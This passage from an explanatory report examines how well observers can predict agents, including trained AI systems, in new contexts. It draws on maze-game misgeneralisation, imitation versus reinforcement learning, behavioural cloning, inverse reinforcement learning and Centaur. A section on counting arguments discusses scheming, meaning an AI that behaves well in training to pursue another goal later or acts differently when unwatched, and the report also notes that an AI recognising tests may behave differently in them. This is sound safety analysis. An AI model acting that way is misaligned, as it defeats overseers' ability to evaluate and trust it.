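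This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the separating levels, the new context contains only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the reward is correct in all of them. The last condition would fail for the code-checking AI, because the engineer who supplied the labels could not recognise subtle faults. An adversary that searched for code with subtle faults would only train the AI more thoroughly to repeat the engineer's opinion.

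### How many separating levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the two objectives in three maze games, with separating levels making up from 0.001% to 10% of the training levels. For comparison, they also trained some agents without separating levels and others only on separating levels. The standard method draws levels at random and maximises average reward.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Separating levels that standard training needed |
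|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well in ordinary levels but pursued the wrong goal in levels that separated it from the intended one. A 2% share of misplaced coins largely fixed this problem in the CoinRun agents, but 2% would not have been enough in two of these games.

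The regret-based methods approximate the adversary by collecting levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward, and training on them repeatedly. One of these methods, ACCEL, also edits the levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were separating levels, and some succeeded with fewer. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible reward for each level, ACCEL did well in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

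Outside simple games, the best possible reward is usually impossible to calculate, so the practical version uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level. That worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent rarely opened all the chests in a separating level by luck. If each chest is worth 1 point, and an agent that has never opened more than 2 of the 3 opens 1.8 on average, its estimated regret is 0.2 but its true regret is 1.2. The adversary then skips the level the agent most needs to practise.

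These methods also struggled when separating levels were very rare, because they could not repeat a level they had never drawn. ACCEL could succeed even when the original training levels included no separating levels, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

The change from the wrong goal to the intended one was gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but with the cheese in different positions. With more separating levels in training, or a better method, the mouse reached the cheese in a larger share of positions. A forecast that a partly trained mouse would get the cheese could therefore be right when the cheese was in one part of the maze and wrong when it was in another.

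### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers instead of being rewarded for its own. A 2025 study directly compared this method with reinforcement learning and led to a slogan that researchers have argued about since.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. In the training instructions, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, finding a route through city streets, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows success rates under the new rules, measured for the routes as the share of individual steps that were correct.

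| Task | At the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Routes, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Routes, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The rule never changed in training, so "follow the rule in the instructions" and "count face cards as 10" led to the same answers, and neither method penalised a model for ignoring the instructions. The difference between the last two columns must therefore come largely from inductive bias, although the reinforcement learning also started from a model that had some training by imitation.

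*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models learned to move with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and then had to use numbers, letters or other symbols instead. Models trained by plain imitation saw their success rate fall to zero with the new commands.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the game. Its instructions required numbers, but the game still accepted only the old words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the instructions. The imitation-trained Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had kept its skill but no longer used that part of the instructions. It failed the real test completely, but anyone who knew its strategy could have predicted that.

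Lin and colleagues then changed the training examples. In some runs, each example used four random words as commands and explained what they meant. In others, the examples included written reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates, with a range for the three new sets of commands.

| Training | Familiar commands | New commands | Fake game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% |
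| Imitation, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 0% |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 3% |
| Imitation, with both | 100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 0% |

Varying the commands in training was enough to make imitation work with commands the model had never seen, but it didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, success was 19% after plain imitation, 9% with varied commands and 40% with both changes. Variety in training rules out only the strategies that fail on the varied examples, and changing the names of the moves doesn't rule out a shallow way of planning them.

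This comparison of the two methods is not quite fair. The written reasoning came from another model that had already learned the same task by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also reported the version of each model with the best average across the tests, including those with new rules. A developer could not choose a version this way before meeting the new context. A second model, Llama, scored only 43% on familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, so it had not learned the task well. With Llama, reinforcement learning did beat the best imitation method on a five-card version of the card game, by 37% to 23%.

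Studies from 2026 still disagree about whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat imitation at translating legal texts. It also reviews other work in which reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar data, including by 8 percentage points on medical questions. But Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that many comparisons give the imitation-trained model too little data. Reinforcement learning generates many attempted answers, called rollouts. When Hou and colleagues matched the total number of rollouts, imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and with a careful mixture of sources it did better. The larger sets of examples included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which helped in new contexts.

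Part of the disagreement is about how the experiments trained models and what they measured. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some earlier studies trained for a short time or without long written reasoning. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether a new skill carries over to new situations. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that poor results from imitation may come from poor training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

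Reinforcement learning and imitation may still differ in bias. According to earlier studies reviewed by Lin and colleagues, reinforcement learning tends to leave a model closer to the one it started from. If the original model followed instructions, a smaller change would be less likely to destroy that habit. Lin and colleagues tested this by penalising models for moving away from the original during imitation. The penalty helped with new commands, but less than varying the commands did.

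An observer who knows only that a model learned by imitation therefore can't predict with much confidence how it will handle new rules. Knowing whether the instructions ever changed during training is more useful.

### Does it matter how many strategies fit?

If far more unintended strategies than intended ones fit the training data, training may seem likely to produce an unintended one. This is a *counting argument*. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives its general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

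The best-known example concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith observed that a schemer could do well in training with almost any long-term goal, while other systems need fairly specific goals. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

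Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that was trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers and learned to add pairs it had never seen. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for nearly all the remaining pairs. If training picked one of them at random, the network would get about one new sum in 20,000 right.

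Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. These networks did almost no better than chance on new examples. Many had settings close to those of a normal network that got 98.5% right, yet ordinary training did not lead to them.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, we could add a player who always cooperates to the ten kinds who stop cooperating after different numbers of defections. This player gets a probability of 1/11 if we count all eleven kinds separately, but 1/2 if we count only two possibilities, "always cooperates" and "eventually stops".

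### Counting settings instead of strategies

Several people replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's possible settings, many of which can produce the same behaviour. If simple strategies correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, counting settings predicts that networks will usually generalise.

For example, a tiny network has two switches, x₁ and x₂, each worth 0 when off and 1 when on. A light comes on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. The settings w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, which allows 27 combinations. Suppose the light stays off when both switches are off and when only one is on. The network could be following either of two strategies, never turning on the light or turning it on only when both switches are on.

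An observer who counts strategies will give each a 50% probability. But 12 of the 27 combinations never turn on the light, and only one (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b = −1) turns it on exactly when both switches are on. If training picked at random among the 13 settings that fit, the light would stay off in the new situation with probability 12/13, or about 92%.

This explains how a network could favour simple strategies, but it does not settle the dispute about unintended ones. Suppose that, in a larger network, 12 combinations of settings produced the intended strategy and 20 unintended strategies had one combination each. The intended strategy would be 12 times as likely as any other single strategy, but the network would still learn an unintended one 20 times out of 32. The chance of an unintended strategy depends on how many there are and how likely each one is, and nobody can yet calculate either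 for a large network.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay disagreed on this point. One argued that once strategies have different weights, the conclusion depends entirely on the weights, and counting the strategies adds nothing. The commenter also noted that adding CoinRun levels with misplaced coins to training worked, even though a vast number of odd strategies would have fitted those levels too. Others replied that unintended strategies could still outweigh the intended one, even when simpler strategies are given more weight.

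Another reply was that scheming is a special case, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted. Adding more varied examples would therefore not rule out any of its possible goals. The CoinRun agents could not do this, so their training is weak evidence about schemers. Belrose and Pope would reject the idea that a goal exists inside a system separately from its behaviour. They treat a goal as a summary of behaviour, so for them the question is which behaviour training favours. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

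They also suggest that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. This would count against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that nobody was watching. The argument is reasonable, but they support it only briefly, and such a bias cannot be absolute. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, sometimes behaved harmfully just because a trip was a fishing trip. That model had learned from harmful data, though, so it doesn't show that scheming would appear without such data.

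The addition example is strong evidence against counting functions, but it concerns new sums of the same kind as the training examples. The bracket models are a better test of what happens in separating situations. There are 2^1,000 ways to label the 1,000 test strings, and 60 one-layer models all produced the same labelling, which would be practically impossible if training picked one at random. Yet most of the two-layer models, which learned from the same data and did equally well on it, gave the opposite answer to the one-layer models on most of those strings.

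## How does the predictor's own method affect how sharply prediction fails?

Suppose two observers have watched the same rats find food in the west arm of a plus-maze, always starting from the north. One expects the rats to repeat their right turn at the junction, while the other has inferred that they are heading for the place where the food is. Both have been right every time. When the rats start from the south instead, the observer who inferred a goal is right about most of them on day 8, but the observer who expected a right turn is right about most of them on day 16.

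The rats behave the same way whoever is watching, so any difference in accuracy comes from how each observer uses the record to predict behaviour in a new situation. Another observer might give each explanation a 50% probability, and so would not make a confident forecast on either day.

| Method | What the observer assumes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions | Situations that look alike call for the same action | Unfamiliar situations, and familiar cues that no longer go with the action |
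| Infer goals and beliefs, then plan from them | The agent pursues those goals in a way the observer understands | A wrong goal, or a wrong idea of how the agent decides |
| Average over candidate strategies | The real strategy is on the list, with a reasonable probability | A missing strategy, or one with far too low a probability |

### How a copier's mistakes add up

Engineers also use copying to build systems that act, and call it *behavioural cloning*. They record an expert, such as a human driver, train a system to give the expert's action in each recorded situation, and then let the system act in the expert's place.

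A model trained to copy an expert can be nearly perfect on recordings of the expert and still do badly when it acts on its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier result that a model with error rate e in the expert's situations can make up to eT² mistakes over T steps.

Until its first mistake, the copier meets the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it makes its first mistake at any particular step is at most e. After that, it may be somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t therefore leads to at most T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Adding up all the steps gives

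eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

This is never more than eT². The next table shows the expected number of mistakes for a copier with an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | If it recovers immediately | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

A copier that never recovers from a mistake makes about 90 times as many mistakes in 100 steps as in 10. Ross and Bagnell found a task in which the number of extra mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

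An observer who forecasts only the agent's next action, and sees what the agent did before forecasting again, avoids this problem. The observer's mistakes don't affect where the agent goes, so the observer makes only about eT of them. But errors build up again if the observer must forecast a whole sequence in advance. If a forecast of a driver's route gets one turn wrong, it puts the driver on a street the real driver never entered, and every later step of the forecast starts from there.

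Ross and colleagues developed a method called DAgger to stop errors from building up in a model that copies an expert. They let the model act, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. They then retrain the model on all the data so far and repeat the process. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

Suppose the final copier has an error rate of e in the situations it reaches itself, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the copier replaces the expert one step at a time, each replacement adds at most ue on average, so T replacements add at most ueT.

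If a driver can always steer back into the lane within a few steps, u stays small however long the journey is. With u = 3 and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 3. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the limit is eT² again. The method also needs an expert who can say what to do in strange situations and a copier that can learn the answers.

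### When more information makes a copier worse

A copier may also learn to rely on the wrong part of a situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving system whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. An otherwise identical system that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

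Suppose the driver brakes for five seconds in every minute and the camera takes ten pictures a second. Of the 600 pictures from each minute, 50 show braking. A copier that brakes whenever the light is already on gets two of them wrong, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops, so it is 99.7% accurate on the recordings. When the copier drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

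An observer who used the same rule to forecast a human driver would also be 99.7% accurate, but could not predict when the driver would start to brake. If the bulb burnt out, the observer would never forecast braking, and accuracy would fall to 92% even though the person drove the same way as before.

de Haan and colleagues tested this in two control tasks and three Atari games by showing some copiers the previous action. All the copiers made almost no errors on recordings kept back from training. But those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action made a copier better at predicting the expert's recorded moves and worse at playing.

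Another cited experiment, by Wang and colleagues, used a realistic driving game to compare a system that could see the car's recent path with one that could not.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on recordings would have picked the worse driver. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes reliance on the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. Other cues can mislead in the same way. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot can grasp the cup every time by looking only at the bowl, but this stops working when somebody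 moves one of them.

### Why inferred goals can transfer

An observer who infers an agent's goal can predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Suppose a courier robot crosses a town with 20 streets, each of which may be open or closed, giving about a million possible layouts. An observer who has copied the robot's turns with every street open can forecast its path only in that layout. If another observer knows the robot's destination and that it takes the shortest open route, they can forecast its path in every layout with an open route to the destination.

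This works only if the robot knows which streets are closed and the observer has inferred the right goal, which the record may not determine. Inferring goals also doesn't remove the risk of causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which systems learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of examples. In three robot tasks, the systems learned to reward the wrong features, even with large numbers of comparisons.

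The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. Common choices are that the agent always acts optimally, or that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when this assumption is wrong. They think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

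Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. If an observer thinks a customer at the drinks machine is twice as sensitive to differences in value as they really are, the observer will infer differences half as large as the real ones. The two errors will cancel in every forecast, as long as the customer's sensitivity stays the same. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), investigates exactly which errors are harmless under each common behavioural model.

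Other errors cancel out only in the old context. Suppose a courier robot is indifferent between a job worth 4 now and delivering a parcel one step later. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the delivery must be worth 8. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 will infer that the delivery is worth 5, because 0.8 × 5 is also 4. The table shows what happens when the delay changes.

| Delay before delivery | Parcel's real value to the robot now | Observer's estimate | Small jobs for which the forecast is wrong |
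|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (familiar) | 4 | 4 | none |
| None | 8 | 5 | worth between 5 and 8 |
| 3 steps | 1 | 2.56 | worth between 1 and 2.56 |

The observer was right about every offer when deliveries took one step, but underestimated the parcel's appeal when there was no delay and overestimated it when the delay was long.

A forecast based on an agent's goals can even be worse than one that assumes it will repeat its past behaviour. An observer who thought the overtrained rats pressed the lever because they wanted pellets would have expected them to stop once the pellets became unattractive. The rats kept pressing, as an observer who assumed they would repeat their past behaviour would have predicted.

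### Economic models and black boxes

Economists have compared the two approaches using people's choices about money. Their traditional models describe what people value and how they weigh risks, while machine-learning methods can fit almost any pattern that links a choice to its circumstances. Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that these methods can now beat traditional models at predicting the results of bargaining, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages.

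*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this advantage carries over to new contexts, using 44 groups of people from 14 papers. The task was to predict each person's *certainty equivalent*, the fixed sum they consider as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

The study compared two economic models with two black boxes, so called because it is hard to see how they reach their predictions. *Expected utility* has one adjustable number, which describes how quickly extra money loses its appeal. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four, so it can also account for people treating losses differently from gains and giving some probabilities too much weight. The black boxes were a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, and *kernel regression*, which relies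 most on similar past cases.

The first column of figures below shows each method's average error, relative to the random forest, when the researchers trained and tested it on the same group. The other two columns give the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, across all pairs of groups, when they trained it on one group and tested it on another.

| Method | Error in the same group, relative to random forest | Typical error in a new group | Error in a new group, relative to the best fit there |
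|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 |

Within a group, the black boxes predicted slightly better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases. In new groups, their worst errors were about twice as large. The random forest still predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two were close. But in the most extreme pair, the random forest's error was almost 33 times as large.

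Andrews and colleagues explain the failures with a small example. Suppose the only observation is that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree simply learns to answer $3. Expected utility finds a number a for which

3^a = 0.5 × 10^a

which gives a ≈ 0.58. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. Now take a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which people value at $11. The tree still answers $3. Expected utility gives about $10.90. (The paper has $10.80, because it uses a value for its parameter that doesn't fit the first lottery.)

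So black boxes should predict worse than economic models mainly when the lotteries change, not when only the people do. The data support this. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries, and people in nearly all of them faced the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers transferred the methods from country to country, the ranges of error for the black boxes and the economic models were indistinguishable.

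In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. The random forest's error in a new group was on average 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of these three, compared with 1.4 times after training on one of the others. The gap also narrowed when the methods trained on three groups instead of one. An observer can therefore get some warning of a sharp failure by checking how varied the record is.

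A predictor may be able to combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. It priced financial options better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. But prices reflect the choices of many traders, so this is only indirect evidence about predicting one person's behaviour.

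### A language model trained on human choices

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to predict people by copying them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Centaur* and later described it in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Given a written account of an experiment, including the participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. Binz and colleagues reported that it predicted new participants better than models designed for particular tasks, and that it could also predict behaviour in unfamiliar tasks and subject areas.

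Critics responded by altering the written accounts. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur on little more than the participants' earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, removed the instructions, kept only the choices, or inserted misleading instructions. Each team studied four experiments, and they found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the earlier choices.

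If Centaur relies mainly on patterns in past choices, it should fail when new instructions would make people choose differently. But good performance without instructions is weak evidence that it relies mainly on those patterns, because a record of the choices and their results often makes the task obvious, and a person's earlier choices help to predict the next one.

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using 14 smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. In about 30 experiments, they kept the form of each account but replaced what participants saw, and the results of their choices, with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so these models, at least, were not relying only on past choices.

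They then tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. The score is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and always giving that choice a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The first row covers the eight models that were easiest to compare.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
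|---|---|---|
| Scores of eight fine-tuned models | 0.509–0.537 | 0.788–1.033 |
| Best score without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it, out of 14 | 14 | 3 |

The new experiments may have been harder, so the overall rise in scores proves little. But the gap between the best and worst of the eight models was almost nine times as wide on the new experiments as on the familiar ones, and larger models did clearly better. On the familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if its fine-tuning was flexible enough, so an observer choosing a model by those scores would have had little reason to prefer a larger one.

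Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur completes stories about people in experiments rather than taking part itself. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this approach a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur's success on a two-stage task illustrates the point. In this task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and others mix the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduced this range of behaviour without any explicit mechanism for planning ahead in the task.

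### What averaging can and cannot do

An observer can list several strategies instead of choosing one, give each a probability, and average their forecasts. The observer updates the probabilities after each action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the list might contain always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger, with a probability of 1/3 each.

This limits how badly the observer can do over the whole game. Let w be the starting probability of a strategy, and P the probability that it gives to everything the player goes on to do. The average forecast gives those actions a probability of at least w × P, because the other strategies can only add to it. Taking −ln of both sides,

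observer's total score ≤ strategy's total score + ln(1/w)

where lower scores are better, as they were for Centaur. With three equally likely strategies, the extra cost is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, however long the game lasts. If the player uses tit for tat and the partner defects once, the observer gives the player's retaliation and return to cooperation probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, as before, which cost 0.41 and 0.69. The total is 1.1, and after that the observer knows the strategy and makes no more errors. An observer who had been certain of grim trigger would have given the return to cooperation a probability of zero, and the cost would be infinite.

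The list must include the player's real strategy, or one close to it. A player who chooses partly at random will soon do something that none of these three strategies permits, so the observer should also allow for mistakes. The starting probabilities matter too, as they did for the proposer in the ultimatum game.

Averaging forecasts also differs from averaging actions. If half of the candidate strategies would steer left around a tree and half would steer right, the average action is to drive straight into it. de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to copy an expert using many different sets of possible causes. Acting directly on the mixture helped in some tasks, but worked much less well than identifying the correct causes.

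An observer can estimate the risk of error without listing strategies. Andrews and colleagues used the errors from all their pairs of groups to calculate a range for the error on the next group. If the next group comes from the same source as the other 44, and the observer trains a random forest on one randomly chosen group, there is at least an 81% chance that the forest's typical error on the next group will be between $2.71 and $31.39. The range is wide, but it gives the observer a reason not to rely on the small errors within a single group.

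Averaging does not necessarily make the best guess more accurate. After the partner's defection, an observer who is certain of tit for tat and one who averages both guess that the player will retaliate. If the three strategies are equally common, both are right about two-thirds of players, but only the observer who averages expects to be wrong about a third of them.

That doubt is useful if the observer can decline to act. Suppose acting on a correct forecast earns 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 10, and not acting scores 0. The observer who is certain of tit for tat acts every time and loses an average of 2.67 points per player. The observer who averages can calculate this loss in advance and so does not act, but still cannot tell which players would have cooperated.

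## What evidence can tell the strategies apart before the context changes?

An observer who can't tell whether a player uses tit for tat or grim trigger could play as the partner, defect on purpose and watch how the player responds, instead of waiting for somebody else to defect. If the player is a machine, the observer could also examine its internal workings or find out how it learned the game.

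### Choosing a test

Moore's distinguishing experiments showed that an observer can tell two machines apart by giving them a suitable sequence of inputs. With several candidates, the observer also has to choose which test to run first. A rat that has learned to run from the north arm of a plus-maze to food in the west arm may be going to a particular place, turning right, or heading west. The experimenter can start the rat in the south arm, or slide the maze two arm lengths west so that the east arm ends where the food used to be.

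| Test | Go to the place | Turn right | Head west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the training run | west arm | west arm | west arm |
| Start in the south arm | west arm | **east arm** | west arm |
| Move the maze | **east arm** | west arm | west arm |
| Move the maze and start in the south arm | east arm | east arm | **west arm** |

Suppose the experimenter gives the three strategies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table. Repeating the training run would not help tell them apart. Starting the rat in the south arm has a 30% chance of identifying the strategy in one test, because only a rat that turns right would go east. Moving the maze has a 50% chance, and doing both has a 20% chance. If the first test leaves two candidates, one more test will separate them. The experimenter therefore needs an average of 1.5 tests in total if the first is moving the maze, 1.7 if it is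 starting in the south arm, and 1.8 if it is doing both.

Real rats sometimes depart from their strategy. If a rat follows its strategy on only 90% of runs, going east in the moved maze raises the probability that the strategy is "go to the place" from 50% to 90%, instead of to 100%. Going east again would raise it to about 99%, provided the first test did not change what the rat does. Randomness also means that the test with the most uncertain result is not always the best one. If every candidate strategy would leave the rat choosing at random, the result is as uncertain as a coin toss but gives no information about which strategy the rat is using.

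Some tests lose the tester many points. A partner who defects against a grim-trigger player gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but can get at most 1 point in each later round. If 20 rounds remain after the defection, the partner loses at least 38 points overall. Against tit for tat, the same test loses only 1 point if the partner goes straight back to cooperating. The partner cannot know which loss will follow until after defecting.

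### Finding a goal by changing the environment

An observer trying to identify an agent's goal may face infinitely many candidates. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can choose which environments to watch the agent in. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches.

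Changing the units of reward, for example by doubling every reward, never affects an agent's choices. Amin and Singh call the resulting ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions lead to the same choices in the environments tried so far but would lead to different choices in others, so an observer can reduce it by trying more environments.

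In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Because square y lies on some of the shortest paths, the agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent stays wherever it goes and has a discount factor of 0.8, y must then be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

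If the observer can build any environment at all, a short procedure identifies the whole reward:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which it values more. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent either stay for good or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it stays, offer a better gamble next time, and if it gambles, offer a worse one.

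Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and some other state is worth 0.7. The agent will refuse to swap that state for a 50% chance of the best state and otherwise the worst. It will accept a 75% chance and refuse a 62.5% chance, so its value for the state must be between 0.625 and 0.75. Each further gamble halves this range. The observer can test all the states at the same time, so for 100 states it needs 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to locate every other value to within 0.01. For a million states, it would need only 47 environments in total.

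Real experimenters often have only a limited choice of environments in which to observe an agent. For this case, Amin and Singh proposed a *greedy* rule, which picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most rewards even if the agent makes the least informative choice. They treated each possible reward as a point in space and measured the remaining rewards by volume. If the best possible plan is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule will rule out at least that volume, minus 1% of the total volume, with at most about 4.6n environments.

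An approximate version was tested in simulated mazes of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The error in the table is the largest mistake about the value of any square.

| Mazes observed | How the observer chose them | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best result from many single mazes | over 5 |
| 25 | at random | 0.97 |
| 16 | greedy rule | 0.97 |
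| 25 | greedy rule | 0.27 |

This difference matters because an error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the gap between a square worth 1 and a square worth nothing. The random choices also seemed to stop helping after a while, probably because the new mazes were too similar to the earlier ones.

These figures come from simulations in which the observer saw what the agent would do from every square of every maze. Amin and Singh also considered observers who see only the path an agent takes, which reveals less. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which an observer can identify the reward, up to a constant, by watching experts act under different dynamics. But the observers in those studies did not choose the environments.

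### Differences nobody thought to test

In the plus-maze, a rat that goes west both when the maze is moved and when it starts from the south arm may be choosing the direction west, or it may be running towards a window on the west side of the room. Neither test can separate these strategies. Covering the window would, but the experimenter would first have to notice that the window might matter.

Amin and Singh's method doesn't need a list of candidate goals, because it starts with every possible reward for the given states. But the observer still has to decide what counts as a state. If the states are the squares of a maze, no choice of walls will reveal that the agent prefers a square only when the light is on. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so an agent that runs towards y out of habit would appear to value y.

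A test result may also go out of date, as it did when Packard and McGaugh's rats switched from going to a place to repeating a turn. And if an AI system can recognise tests, its behaviour in them may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even if the observer chose the tests well.

### Traces of a rule in the bracket models

The internal workings of an AI system might reveal its strategy while it is still in a familiar context. Li and colleagues tried to use the internal workings of their bracket models to predict whether a model would follow the counting rule or the nesting rule on new strings.

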